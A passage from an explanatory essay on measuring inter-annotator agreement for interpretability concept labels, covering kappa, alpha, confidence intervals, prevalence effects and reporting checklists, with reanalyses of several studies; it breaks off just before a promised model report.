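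Two people each answered only three to five questions about each of 40 features, and the correlation between their accuracies was 0.87. So they largely found the same features easy or difficult, but this doesn't show that they chose the same texts. If each person answers two of four questions correctly, both have an accuracy of 50%, even if one is right on the first two and the other on the last two.

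This matters less here than it would for labels, because every question has a right answer. If both people score highly on a feature, they must mostly have chosen the same texts. The correlation is least informative about features with middle-range scores. For those, agreement on individual questions would show whether people had noticed the same partial pattern.

Agreement can also be high when the correlation is modest. In *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three annotators studied texts that activated a feature, wrote a one-sentence explanation, and predicted which of 15 new texts would activate the feature. Each annotator did this for 30 features, making 450 predictions. GPT-5-mini did the same task.

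| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions that matched GPT-5-mini | 97.8% | 96.7% | 97.6% |
| Correlation of scores | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The correlation compares each feature's score, which is based on how many of its 15 predictions were right. Most features of this kind score above 90%, so the scores vary little, and one or two differing predictions can change a feature's rank considerably. A correlation of 0.63 can therefore occur even when only 15 of the 450 predictions differ.

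### How closely do language models match people?

Jin and colleagues don't report how often their annotators agreed with each other, but a lower limit can be calculated from their table. The three annotators differed from GPT-5-mini on 10, 15 and 11 predictions. If they all saw the same texts, the number of texts on which two annotators differed from each other can't exceed the sum of their differences from the model. Agreement between pairs of annotators must therefore have averaged at least 94.7%. The same inequality limits the inflation from a consolidated answer, but here the annotators had no part in producing the reference answers.

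The study doesn't correct the 97.3% average match for chance either. Kappa would be about 0.93 if a quarter of the answers were "yes", and about 0.72 if only 5% were. The model therefore seems to be a good substitute for these annotators on this task. But the task is prediction, and a person and a model can make the same predictions from differently worded explanations.

Language models are less exact substitutes for human annotators in the intruder test. In the 40-feature comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's, so a study with a single human annotator could have reported either figure. People mostly scored higher than the model. A threshold such as "interpretable above 60% accuracy" would therefore accept fewer features if applied to the model's scores, although the ranking would be similar. Paulo and Belrose see the lower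 scores as good news, because they suggest that the model isn't finding patterns that people can't see.

Liu and colleagues compared their automatic plausibility score, produced by the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with the two researchers' ratings. The model's decisions on whether a feature passed matched one researcher's for 38 of 40 features and the other's for 37. When a second language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reassessed explanations from the full set of 250 features, it matched only 80.4% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's decisions. Agreement with the researchers may have been higher because the smaller sample contained clearer cases, or it may partly be luck.

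Statistics for rankings need a chance correction too. In the cross-layer study, four language models rated the concepts from four methods, and the team measured their agreement with Kendall's W. This statistic is 1 if all judges produce the same ranking and 0 if their rankings cancel out completely. With m judges, random rankings give an average W of 1/m, here 0.25. W also determines the average rank correlation between two judges, which is (mW − 1) / (m − 1):

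| Data | Kendall's W | Average correlation between two judges |
|---|---|---|
| Online comments | 0.900 | 0.87 |
| Film reviews | 0.475 | 0.30 |
| News | 0.225 | −0.03 |

The overall W of 0.533, which the study calls moderate consensus, is the mean of one very high value and two low ones. On news, the judges' rankings agreed no more than random rankings would.

Language models can also write the labels. In the code study, an expert compared GPT-4o's labels for the clusters with the human ones, and judged GPT-4o's semantic labels better for 83.2% of the clusters and its syntactic labels better for 38.4%. The main text mentions "human annotators", but according to the appendix there was only one expert, so agreement on these judgements can't be measured. The questions also named GPT-4o as the source of the labels, which could have influenced the answers. The expert could answer "same" as well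 as "no", and the study doesn't separate the two, so the human syntactic labels weren't necessarily better for the other clusters.

### Does a higher kappa mean better concepts?

A higher kappa is evidence for better concepts only if the studies match in task, sample and prevalence, and these studies don't:

| Study | Question | Items and people | Result | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* | Does the token or the cluster explain the prediction? | Unknown number, 3 people | κ 0.577 and 0.525 | Number of items, raw agreement |
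| *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* | What did the model predict? | 19 sentences, 14 people | κ 0.59 and 0.864 | Share of positive guesses |
| Liu and colleagues | How are input and output related? | 40 features, 2 people | κ 0.576 | How often each label occurred |
| Paulo and Belrose | Which text is the intruder? | 40 features, 2 people | Correlation 0.87 | Agreement on single questions |
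| Jin and colleagues | Will the text activate the feature? | 450 texts, 3 people | 97.3% match with a model | Agreement between people |

The BERT study's kappa of 0.61 for meaningful clusters would fall in the middle of this table, but unlike the other figures, it measures agreement between annotators and a consolidated answer.

Sampling can change kappa even within one study. Liu and colleagues deliberately chose features with low, middle and high scores. Their raw agreement of 92.5% and kappa of 0.826 for pass decisions imply that roughly 69% of the ratings were passes (31% would give the same kappa). At least 80% of the full set of 250 features passed. With the same raw agreement, kappa would be 0.77 if 80% of the ratings were passes and 0.58 if 90% were.

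The comparison in the cross-layer study is the fairest, because the same number of people judged both methods on the same sentences, but prevalence could still explain the gap in kappa. If pairs of annotators agreed 93.2% of the time on both methods, kappa would be 0.864 for a method whose guesses were evenly split between positive and negative, and 0.59 for one with 91% of guesses on one side. Guesses that one-sided would also match the model about half the time, which is close to the 54% reported for clustering. The baseline would still be poor, since clouds that all look positive provide little information about individual predictions. However, kappa alone can't show whether the clouds all look alike or people read them differently. Sampling error is also a concern, with only 19 sentences.

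### Vague labels are easy to agree on

Annotators can also agree more because their labels are less specific. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features of two language models that an expert had described by hand. The expert used only 235 different descriptions, and 82.1% of the features shared theirs with at least one other. The description "plural nouns" appeared on 101 features, across 18 combinations of layer and component. The reported totals for the two models, 470 and 277, add up to 747 rather than 722, and the one duplicate McCann mentions doesn't explain the difference.

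Each description can be true of its feature without identifying it. McCann calculates that someone who has read the description is still as uncertain as if they were choosing among about seven features. The expert's notes contain some of the missing detail. Among the features labelled "plural nouns", one responds in algebra, another in scientific texts and another in several languages.

The data contain only one description per feature, so they can't show how well people agree. But if a second expert had also written "plural nouns" for all 101 features, this would count as complete agreement under every kappa. The correction for chance wouldn't help much, because two people who picked descriptions at random with the frequencies in this collection would choose the same one only about 3% of the time.

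Comparing sets of labels by kappa can favour the less informative set, as an invented example shows. Half of the features respond to plural nouns and half to verbs, and two annotators always recognise which. If they write only "plural nouns" or "verbs", kappa is 1. Now suppose they also say whether each feature responds more strongly to scientific or everyday texts, and agree on this for 70% of the features. If the four resulting labels are equally common, chance agreement is 0.25 and kappa falls to (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60, even though the longer labels include everything in the short ones.

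The same problem can arise with clusters. Title case is a common label in the BERT study, and annotators who gave every cluster that label would probably agree very well.

Intruder tests don't necessarily detect vagueness either. In Paulo and Belrose's version, the intruder comes from texts that activate other features, and its highlighted words are chosen at random. Someone who notices only that the other four texts highlight plural nouns could find the intruder, even if a hundred other features would highlight plural nouns too.

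McCann proposes a harder test. For each feature, researchers pick others that tend to be active on the same texts. They then pair texts that activate only the first feature with texts that activate only one of the others. A judge reads the first feature's description and tries to pick the text in each pair that activates it. A description that fits both features equally well scores about 50%, even if it is accurate. McCann has not yet run this test, which would require roughly 32 times the resources of ordinary scoring with the suggested settings.

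A proposal that takes less work is to divide a description's score by the number of features that share it, which would divide the score of "plural nouns" by 101. This also lowers the scores of features that correctly share a description. McCann acknowledges that a model may represent the same concept in several layers, in which case the repeated label is accurate.

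## How certain is a coefficient, and what value is good enough?

Annotators usually judge only a sample of a model's clusters, and another sample would give a different coefficient. Kappa can differ greatly between samples, because a few clusters with the rarer answer can determine most of its value.

### How much depends on one cluster

Removing one cluster at a time from Table A, the ten-cluster example, gives these results:

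| Cluster removed | Observed agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.867 | 0.583 |
| Any one of 1 to 7 (all yes) | 0.852 | 0.571 |
| 8 (two yes, one no) | 0.926 | 0.755 |
| 9 (one yes, two no) | 0.926 | 0.707 |
| 10 (all no) | 0.852 | 0.250 |

Clusters 1 and 10 are both unanimous, so removing either has the same effect on observed agreement. But removing cluster 10 also removes three of the six "no" answers, which raises chance agreement from 0.68 to 0.80 and cuts kappa by more than half. Adding a second unanimous "no" cluster to the full set would raise kappa to 0.69.

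Artstein and Poesio show that when one answer is rare and disagreements are few, kappa roughly equals the specific agreement on the rare answer. If only a handful of clusters received that answer, kappa can't be precise, however many other clusters the annotators judged.

### An interval from the bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates how much a coefficient would vary between samples by drawing new samples from the existing one:

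1. Draw N clusters at random from the N in the study, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep all the answers for a cluster together.
2. Calculate the coefficient from the drawn clusters, including a new chance term.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Sort the results. The values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% are the limits of a 95% interval.

Table A is small enough that we can calculate the probability of every possible draw. The interval for kappa runs from −0.07 to 1, so we can learn almost nothing about kappa from ten clusters of this kind. About 35% of draws leave out cluster 10. In 2.8% of draws, every cluster is a unanimous "yes", so kappa is 0/0. The interval excludes those draws, but software that counts them as 1 or 0 could give different limits.

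The same steps work for alpha. Artstein and Poesio report that Krippendorff considers the distribution of alpha unknown and therefore recommends the bootstrap.

### An interval from a formula

Gwet (2020), in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, gives a formula that needs no resampling. It calculates a value for each cluster that reflects the cluster's influence on kappa, and then measures how widely these values spread. With P_i for the agreement on cluster i, the first step is

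κ_i = (P_i − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

A cluster also affects kappa through the chance term. To include this, take the pooled share of each answer given for the cluster and average these shares. Call the result e_i. For cluster 8 of Table A, with two "yes" answers and one "no", it is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.6. The adjusted value and the variance are

κ*_i = κ_i − 2(1 − κ)(e_i − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

variance of κ = (1 − f) / [N(N − 1)] × Σ (κ*_i − κ)²

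Here f is the share of all existing clusters that the annotators judged, or zero if the supply is practically unlimited.

In Table A, the adjusted values are 0.69 for each of clusters 1 to 7, −0.88 for cluster 8, −0.35 for cluster 9 and 2.25 for cluster 10. Their mean is 0.583, the same as kappa. Cluster 10 contributes 47% of the sum of squares, and the seven unanimous "yes" clusters together contribute 1%. The standard error, the square root of the variance, is 0.255. The interval extends 2.26 standard errors either side of kappa, from 0.01 to 1.16, where 2.26 is the value of Student's t for ten clusters. Kappa cannot exceed 1, so the upper limit shows that the formula's large-sample approximation fails here.

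Gwet tested the formula on an artificial population of 3,500 items, seven raters and five equally common categories, with a true kappa of 0.56. He drew 100,000 samples of each size. The 95% intervals contained the true value 93.0% of the time with 10 items and 94.9% with 50. These conditions were easier than those in Table A because no category was rare.

He also tested a standard error that Fleiss and two colleagues published in 1979, which SPSS and an R package had implemented. Confidence intervals based on it contained the true value only 60% of the time with 10 items and 56% with 50. Fleiss and his colleagues had derived it on the assumption that annotators answer at random, so it can test for zero agreement but can't measure precision. According to *Measures of Agreement with Multiple Raters*, Schouten had already found a correct variance in 1980 for a weighted form of Fleiss' kappa.

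### How precise is the BERT figure?

Dalvi and colleagues don't report an interval, but one can be estimated from their averages for Q1. Those averages match reconstructed counts in which a typical annotator and the final answer both said yes to 234 clusters, both said no to 22, and differed on 23. These counts give a kappa of 0.610, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.76 by Gwet's formula. The interval for observed agreement is much narrower, from about 0.89 to 0.95.

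If the aim is only to describe the 1,000 clusters of the final layer, f is 0.279, and the interval for kappa narrows to between 0.49 and 0.73. Averaging over three annotators should narrow it somewhat further, but less than three independent studies would, because all three judged the same clusters and the study compared them with the same final answers.

The next table keeps kappa at 0.61 and the sample at 279 clusters, and changes only how common "yes" is. The intervals come from Gwet's formula for two sets of answers.

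| Share of "yes" answers | "No" answers per annotator | 95% interval for kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 140 | 0.52 to 0.70 |
| 88% (as in Q1) | 33 | 0.46 to 0.76 |
| 97% | 8 | 0.33 to 0.89 |

When 88% of the answers are "yes", a study would need about 680 clusters to match the precision that 279 give when the answers are evenly split. Adding easy clusters, which everyone accepts, hardly improves precision. Another 234 of them in the sample would have lowered the standard error only from 0.074 to 0.071.

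Artstein and Poesio cite Krippendorff's rule that a sample should be large enough for each category to produce at least five agreements by chance. For Q1, two sets of answers that are each 12% "no" would agree on "no" by chance for about 279 × 0.12² ≈ 4 clusters, just short of five. For a concept label that annotators give to 1% of clusters, the sample would need 50,000 clusters, fifty times as many as the layer has. A separate kappa for such a label will therefore nearly always be imprecise.

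### When the annotators are a sample too

All of these intervals treat the annotators as fixed, so they show how kappa might change if the same people judged other clusters. They don't include the uncertainty from the choice of annotators, which matters for a claim that people in general can recognise the concepts.

*Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters* (Gwet, 2008) gives an example in which nine psychologists sorted 40 images into the five stages of a scale of physical development. Kappa for all nine together was 0.62. Leaving out one psychologist at a time gave values between 0.60 and 0.69.

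Gwet includes this variation by adding a second term to the variance. The term measures how much the annotators differ in their chance-corrected agreement with the group, and it shrinks as the number of annotators grows. In the example, it contributed more than the sampling of images did. The 95% interval widened from 0.53–0.71 to 0.48–0.77, so the psychologists' kappa was no longer significantly different from 0.50. Judging more images would reduce only the first term.

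Gwet's simulations support the method for as few as five annotators and 20 items. For Table A, the second term raises the standard error only from 0.255 to 0.272, but three people are too few to show how much annotators differ. The BERT study also had three annotators.

The bootstrap can't fill this gap because a resample of annotators can include the same person twice, and the coefficient would then compare that person's labels with themselves (Artstein, 2017, *Inter-annotator Agreement*). Artstein recommends calculating agreement for every subgroup instead. In one of his examples, five people judged the output of a text-generation system. Alpha was 0.71 for all five, but ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 across pairs. In Table A, Fleiss' kappa for the three pairs is 0.38, 0.61 and 0.73. Such a range shows whether the overall figure depends on one person, but it isn't a confidence interval.

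### Why a test against zero says little

Software often prints a p-value next to kappa. It is the probability of a kappa at least this far from zero if the annotators had answered at random. Jacob Cohen called evidence of better-than-chance agreement trivial in the 1960 article that introduced his kappa, because researchers expect far more from a measurement. Artstein and Poesio also say that a reliability study is meant to check that annotators stay close to perfect agreement, not just that they do better than chance.

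The 1979 formula shows how low the bar is. With two categories, it simplifies to

standard error if true kappa is zero = √(2 / [N n(n − 1)])

For three annotators and 279 clusters, the standard error of kappa under chance agreement is 0.035, so any kappa above 0.07 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose kappa is 0.07 and 87% of the answers are "yes". When one annotator says no to a cluster, a second says no 19% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. This agreement is statistically significant but too weak to build a data set on.

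A small p-value doesn't mean the result is stable either. The same test gives p ≈ 0.001 for all of Table A but p ≈ 0.19 after cluster 10 is removed.

An interval is more useful than a test against zero because it also shows which higher values are plausible. As James notes, a p-value gives no information about precision. Researchers who want a test can replace zero with the lowest value they would accept, as Donner and Eliasziw proposed in 1987. For Q1 of the BERT study, the reconstructed interval starts at 0.46, so the data don't rule out a true kappa of 0.5.

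### Bands and cut-offs

The most widely used scale for interpreting kappa comes from a 1977 article by the biostatisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch. A kappa below zero counts as poor agreement, up to 0.20 as slight, up to 0.40 as fair, up to 0.60 as moderate, up to 0.80 as substantial, and anything higher as almost perfect. Landis and Koch described these divisions as arbitrary.

Dalvi and colleagues cite this scale when they call their agreement "substantial". Their Q1 average of 0.610 is at the bottom of that band, and two of the three annotators have a kappa of 0.604. The scale usually appears with two decimals, with "moderate" as 0.41 to 0.60 and "substantial" as 0.61 to 0.80, so 0.604 rounds to 0.60 and counts as "moderate". In the reconstruction, one more "no" to a cluster that the final answer accepted would lower the typical annotator's kappa from 0.610 to 0.598. The interval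 covers most of both bands, so the data can't show which word is right.

Krippendorff's standard for content analysis is stricter. Values above 0.800 count as reliable, and values between 0.667 and 0.800 support only tentative conclusions, so 0.610 is too low even for those. Carletta brought these limits into computational linguistics in 1996, and many researchers in that field have since treated them as a target. Krippendorff had offered the lower limit very cautiously, and he later called even 0.800 "a pretty low standard". Neuendorf concluded in a 2002 textbook that 0.90 would be acceptable to everyone and 0.80 would be acceptable in most situations.

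Authors don't use words like "moderate" and "substantial" consistently. Michelli and colleagues call their alpha of 0.77 for the intentions behind metaphors "moderate-to-fair", although it is well above the value that Dalvi and colleagues call substantial.

A verbal scale also does not account for prevalence. The annotators in the earlier example, who each label 90% of clusters correctly, would have "substantial" agreement if half of the clusters were meaningful, "moderate" if 80% were, and "slight" if 99% were.

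Artstein and Poesio found in their own projects that only values above 0.8 ensured reasonable annotation quality, so they would choose 0.8 if the field needed a threshold. But they doubt that one cut-off suits all purposes, since studies of discourse have produced useful collections with agreement of only about 0.7. They also oppose requiring a particular value for publication.

### Comparing with a replication

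A cut-off can instead come from the task itself. James reports that in 2021 Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo called fixed thresholds too rigid for complex or subjective tasks and proposed benchmarks based on replication.

A second team could judge the same sample of clusters under the same instructions. If the first team has a kappa of 0.61 and the second 0.63, values around 0.6 are probably normal for this task with this kind of annotator. If the second team reaches 0.85, the clusters aren't too ambiguous to judge, and the first team may have needed better training. A difference in real prevalence can't explain the gap, because both teams judged the same clusters.

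A replication can't show that the normal value is high enough, since two teams can repeat the same low agreement.

### Judging by the cost of mistakes

Artstein and Poesio, following Krippendorff, say that how much agreement a study needs depends on its purpose. In Q1 of the BERT study, a typical annotator's mistakes nearly cancel out when calculating the share of meaningful clusters, but they make the list of rejected clusters unreliable. The kappa of 0.61 is therefore high enough to estimate that share but too low to study the rejected clusters individually.

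Comparing two layers falls between these purposes. Suppose the final answers are correct and a researcher has only one typical annotator's answers. In the reconstruction, that annotator accepts 96.3% of the meaningful clusters and 38.9% of the others. If one layer has ten percentage points more meaningful clusters than another, the share the annotator accepts will differ by only 10 × (0.963 − 0.389) = 5.7 points on average. Detecting this smaller difference takes about three times as many clusters, but the annotator's mistakes don't change which layer comes out ahead on average.

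### Random and systematic disagreement

Mistakes that follow a pattern can do more harm than random ones, and kappa doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose a careful annotator judges every cluster correctly and accepts half of them as meaningful. A tenth of the clusters are lists of surnames, all of them meaningful. One colleague gives the wrong answer for a random tenth of the clusters. Another rejects every surname cluster and is right about the rest. Both colleagues agree with the careful annotator on 90% of the clusters, and kappa is 0.80 for both.

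The first colleague still accepts nine in ten surname clusters. A program trained on enough of those answers could learn that surnames form a concept, because the mistakes follow no pattern. It would learn the opposite from the second colleague's answers, and more of them would reinforce the error. A researcher could also conclude from the second colleague's answers that the model has no concept of surnames.

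Dennis Reidsma and Jean Carletta made this argument in 2008 with simulations of machine learning. Programs learned well from unreliable labels when the errors were spread evenly, but badly from more reliable labels when the errors formed a pattern. The level of agreement alone therefore doesn't show whether labels are suitable for training. Artstein objects that the errors were artificial, so the simulations show that this can happen but not that it does in real annotation. Artstein and Poesio add that programs can learn labels that aren't meaningful, and that agreement studies are supposed to test whether the labels capture something real.

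The pattern in the surname example is plausible for human annotators. In Liu and colleagues' sparse-autoencoder study, the published figures imply that nearly all of the 12 disagreements involved the same two labels, in the same direction.

Calculating agreement separately for different kinds of item can reveal such patterns. Artstein describes a project in which four people rated the replies of a computer character from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (coherent). Alpha was 0.79 overall, close to Krippendorff's upper threshold. It was also 0.79 for replies that tried to answer the question, but only 0.10 for evasive replies, which made up about half the data. The annotators generally rated evasive replies as less coherent than the others, which raised the overall figure, but they hardly agreed on which evasive replies were better than others.

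An overall kappa for clusters could hide the same thing if annotators easily accept lists of names and disagree about everything else. Checking this takes a larger sample than estimating the overall kappa. If the 36 rejected clusters in the BERT study were spread evenly over six types, each type would have only six, and a kappa for one type could vary as widely as the one for Table A.

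## Which statistic should be used, and how should it be reported?

For yes-or-no answers with none missing, the best choice is observed agreement together with either Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. Other designs need a different coefficient or extra figures:

| Design | What to report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every annotator answers yes or no for every cluster | Observed agreement, with kappa or alpha | Kappa and alpha are almost equal here, so one is enough |
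| Some answers are missing, or clusters have different numbers of annotators | Alpha, with observed agreement | Standard Fleiss' kappa would discard the incomplete clusters |
| Nearly all answers are "yes" | The coefficient, the answer counts, and specific agreement on "yes" and on "no" | A few "no" answers determine the coefficient |
| Annotators give ratings in order, such as 1 to 5 | Alpha with a distance for ordered answers | A near miss is less serious than opposite ratings |
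| A cluster can have several labels | Alpha with a distance chosen in advance, and results for each label | Different distances give different alphas for the same answers |
| Annotators settle on a consolidated answer | Agreement between their original answers | They helped to write the consolidated answer, so they tend to match it |

A study can fall under several rows. For example, a study in which annotators skip some clusters and say yes to nearly all the others should report alpha, the counts and specific agreement.

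### What each figure can answer alone

Observed agreement is the share of comparisons in which two people gave the same answer. It is 87% in Table A, but people who call almost everything meaningful can also reach that figure. Kappa and alpha measure how far the answers distinguish one cluster from another, beyond what the pooled answer shares would produce. They don't show how often people disagreed. For example, a kappa of 0.583 can come from 87% agreement when 80% of the answers are "yes", as in Table A, or from 79% agreement when the answers are evenly split.

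For complete yes-or-no data, the two figures together also reveal how uneven the answers were. They determine the chance term, P_e, as in the earlier calculation for the BERT study, and the share of the more common answer is

[1 + √(2P_e − 1)] / 2

For Table A, P_e is 0.68 and the share is 0.8. The formula doesn't identify which answer was more common, and rounding makes the result imprecise, so authors should still print the counts.

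*Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026) comes close to a complete report. Annotators decided whether each of 120 articles was a valid case of economic policy uncertainty. Before they settled their disagreements, they agreed 87.5% of the time, and 61.25% of the articles counted as valid cases. Fleiss' kappa was 0.74, the fixed-baseline coefficient 0.75 and Gwet's AC1 0.76. A reader can calculate all three coefficients from the two percentages, so printing more than one adds no information. Nearly all of the gap between kappa and observed agreement comes from the ordinary correction for chance. The notes to the table attribute it to prevalence, but kappa would have been only 0.75 with an even split.

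The results for each pair of annotators are more informative. Two pairs agreed on 92.5% and 95% of their 40 articles, and the third on only 75%. The three pairs can't all have judged the same 40 articles. When three people answer yes or no about an article, either none or two of the three pairs disagree, so the total number of disagreements would have to be even. These percentages correspond to 15 disagreements. The third pair may therefore have agreed less often because their articles were harder, not because their judgement was worse.

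Specific agreement matters most when one answer is rare. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators gave each test question one of two labels. In one case they were unanimous on 84% of the questions and AC1 was 0.88, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.25, with an interval that included zero. These figures imply that about 8% of the answers were the rarer label, and that specific agreement on it was only about 31%, meaning that when one annotator chose it, a second did so 31% of the time. Reporting specific agreement explains the gap between AC1 and kappa better than adding a third coefficient would.

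Raw counts are also useful alongside alpha because readers who don't know alpha can understand them. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) used alpha, with ordered categories, because different pairs of its 16 volunteers had rated different items. Alpha was 0.75 for one set of reports and 0.83 for another. Across both sets, the two ratings were identical for 333 of 390 items and at most one point apart for 375.

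### What papers report in practice

Many papers report less than this, or nothing. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Of the 298 papers whose data people had labelled or written, only 156 (52%) reported any agreement statistic.

About 11% of the papers that measured agreement gave only the raw percentage. Just over half printed a value without interpreting it. Others described it in their own words, and some called values below 0.3 reasonable. Only 5% compared their result with an earlier study. In ten cases the authors identified the coefficient only by a label such as "κ" or "IAA" (inter-annotator agreement). Several papers reported Cohen's kappa although more than two people had labelled each item. Klie and colleagues found no confidence intervals for agreement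 values.

Many agreement values also came from small samples. Of 288 values, 91 were calculated on only part of the dataset, and the median size of these samples was 200 items. (The article calls the 288 "papers", but far fewer papers reported agreement, so they must be separate values.) For 46% of the labelled datasets, the authors did not clearly explain how they combined several people's answers into one.

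The reviewers acknowledge that one person coded all 591 papers, so the review has no agreement figure of its own. This matters more for the overall quality ratings than for simple facts, such as whether a paper reports an interval. The sample also favours popular datasets from leading conferences, so the reviewers expect the wider literature to be worse.

More recent reviews have found some progress. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Reporting improved until 2021 and more slowly after 2022, when the conferences introduced a checklist. Papers stated the number of items for 86% of the tasks, but released guidelines for only 34% and mentioned training for 19%. Agreement values were also often missing. Papers that used annotators to evaluate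 a model reported less than papers that built a dataset. Studies of model concepts often use annotators for evaluation, so they probably leave out details too.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues also show how the choice of comparison affects a claim. Their annotators agreed with each other on 79.2% of the entries, with an average alpha of 0.585. The language model agreed with the consolidated entries 79.9% of the time, with an average alpha of 0.606. For a like-for-like comparison, they also compared the model with individual annotators' original entries. Raw agreement fell to 74.8%, below the 79.2% between annotators, but alpha was 0.602, still slightly above their 0.585. Whether the model agrees with annotators as well as they agree with each other therefore depends on the statistic. The averages give rare categories as much weight as common ones, and for one category with very few positive cases,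 alpha between annotators was negative.

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 recent papers in which people judged long machine-written texts. Very few of them justified their sample size or reported statistical confidence. Mei and colleagues suggest that agreement figures may be unnecessary if annotators resolve their disagreements by discussion. Omitting these figures for concept labels would be a mistake, because discussion produces a final label without showing whether other people would have chosen it.

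Their own agreement check avoids this problem. They compared three annotators' answers with a consensus that the two lead authors had produced separately, and found 81% agreement and a kappa of 0.51 on yes-or-no questions. But each annotator's 115 yes-or-no answers covered only five papers, and answers about the same paper are unlikely to be independent.

### Where the published advice differs

James wants researchers to report confidence intervals and how the answers are split between categories, and warns against universal cut-offs. Menzner and Leidner agree on these points but choose a coefficient differently.

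James bases the choice of statistic on the data, with a table showing which coefficients suit categories, ordered ratings or marked passages, which allow missing answers, and how sensitive each is to unbalanced categories. Menzner and Leidner, who start from the research question, recommend that authors first decide whether two annotators leaving out the same label is meaningful, and which model of chance fits the study. Authors should then name their main coefficient before seeing the results and report at least one alternative as a sensitivity check.

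The interpretation of AC1 matters most when nearly all answers are "yes". James lists AC1 as having low sensitivity to imbalance, which could lead a reader to choose it for such data. Menzner and Leidner treat AC1 as measuring something different from kappa, so a high AC1 doesn't correct a low kappa. Their interpretation is safer for clusters, because AC1 can be high even when annotators say "yes" at random.

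James's table also lists Fleiss' kappa as highly sensitive to imbalance but alpha as only moderately sensitive. This difference can't be right for complete yes-or-no data, because the two coefficients are almost equal there.

Klie and colleagues recommend alpha in almost all circumstances. They would use Fleiss' kappa only when researchers assign annotators to items at random, not when the same people judge every item. But alpha pools the answers just as Fleiss' kappa does, so the same objection applies to alpha.

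They also say that authors should rarely use raw agreement and never report it alone. James considers it a useful baseline, and Menzner and Leidner include it among the figures every report needs, but none of them would accept it as the only evidence. Reporting it beside kappa adds only one number and lets readers check the chance term, so a general rule against raw agreement would do more harm than good.

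Menzner and Leidner ask researchers to report the lowest agreement possible given the observed answer shares, a figure James doesn't mention. It is most useful alongside AC1, which can have a high minimum.

James recommends that researchers describe the annotators' background, training and working conditions, and give examples of ambiguous items. Tight deadlines can raise agreement by making judgements superficial. Annotators who have ten seconds per cluster may all say yes to any list that looks roughly coherent.

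### A checklist for concept annotation

The left column combines this advice with the problems described in earlier sections, and the right column applies it to the BERT study by Dalvi and colleagues.

| What to report | What the BERT study reports |
|---|---|
| The question as worded, and the permitted answers | Both, but the instructions for "no" and "don't know" overlap |
| How researchers sampled the clusters | 279 at random from the 1,000 clusters of the final layer |
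| The number of clusters (N) and of annotators per cluster (n) | 279 clusters for Q1, 187 sibling pairs for Q2, three annotators |
| How often annotators gave each answer | Final answers only |
| How the analysts treated "don't know" and blanks | Nothing |
| Whose answers the coefficient compares, and at what stage | Each annotator with the consolidated answer, but the main text calls this inter-annotator agreement |
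| The exact coefficient and the software function | Names of coefficients but no software |
| A confidence interval and how the researchers calculated it | No interval |
| Every annotator's individual answers | Raw annotations to download from the project's dataset page |

The best way to report the answers is to count the clusters that received each combination. In Table A, seven clusters have three "yes" answers, and one cluster each has two, one and none. A reader can recalculate observed agreement, Fleiss' kappa, alpha, specific agreement and an interval from these four counts. If "don't know" is a third possible answer, three annotators can produce ten combinations, which still fit in a small table.

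If annotators assign several labels, readers also need the list of possible labels. Menzner and Leidner recommend stating whether researchers fixed the list beforehand and whether annotators had to consider every label. They also warn against entering a missing decision as 0, because this records a rejection of a label that the annotator was never asked about. The names of software options can also mislead readers. The `kappa` option in their Python package, `ml-agreement`, uses pooled answer shares, so for two annotators it is not Cohen's kappa.

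The sample size should depend on the precision the study needs. As a rule of thumb, Klie and colleagues recommend at least about 500 items to estimate a kappa or alpha of 0.8 to within 0.05. For two annotators and yes-or-no answers, Gwet's variance formula gives nearly the same number if the answers split evenly. But if 88% are "yes", as in Q1 of the BERT study, the same precision requires about 1,360 clusters, more than the 1,000 in the layer. If the aim is to describe only that layer, about 580 clusters are enough.

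Adding annotators doesn't make up for having few items. In *Implicature in Interaction* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), 51 people sorted 30 messages to a chatbot into three classes by what the writer wanted. Fleiss' kappa was 0.414, and the test against zero gave z = 114. This implies a standard error of 0.004, which is valid only for ruling out guessing. The share of people who chose the most popular class ranged from 43% to 100% across the messages, so another 30 messages could give a noticeably different kappa. Hota and Jokinen report the number of people and messages, the raw agreement (0.612) and this range, so readers can see the problem.

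A confidence interval must also reflect how the researchers collected the items. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, 140 of the double-rated items came from 20 AI models, seven from each. A bootstrap that resamples single items would treat them as independent and could make the interval too narrow, so it should resample whole models, keeping each model's items together. The same applies when researchers take many clusters from each of a few models or layers and want to generalise beyond them.

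Releasing each annotator's individual answers lets others fill in most of what a report omits. They can treat "don't know" differently, calculate a different coefficient, or check whether one annotator caused most of the disagreement. Klie and colleagues couldn't calculate intervals for the agreement values in their review because they didn't have the original answers.

### A model report for Table A

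A study with the data in Table A could report its agreement as follows. The sampling details are invented, like the answers.

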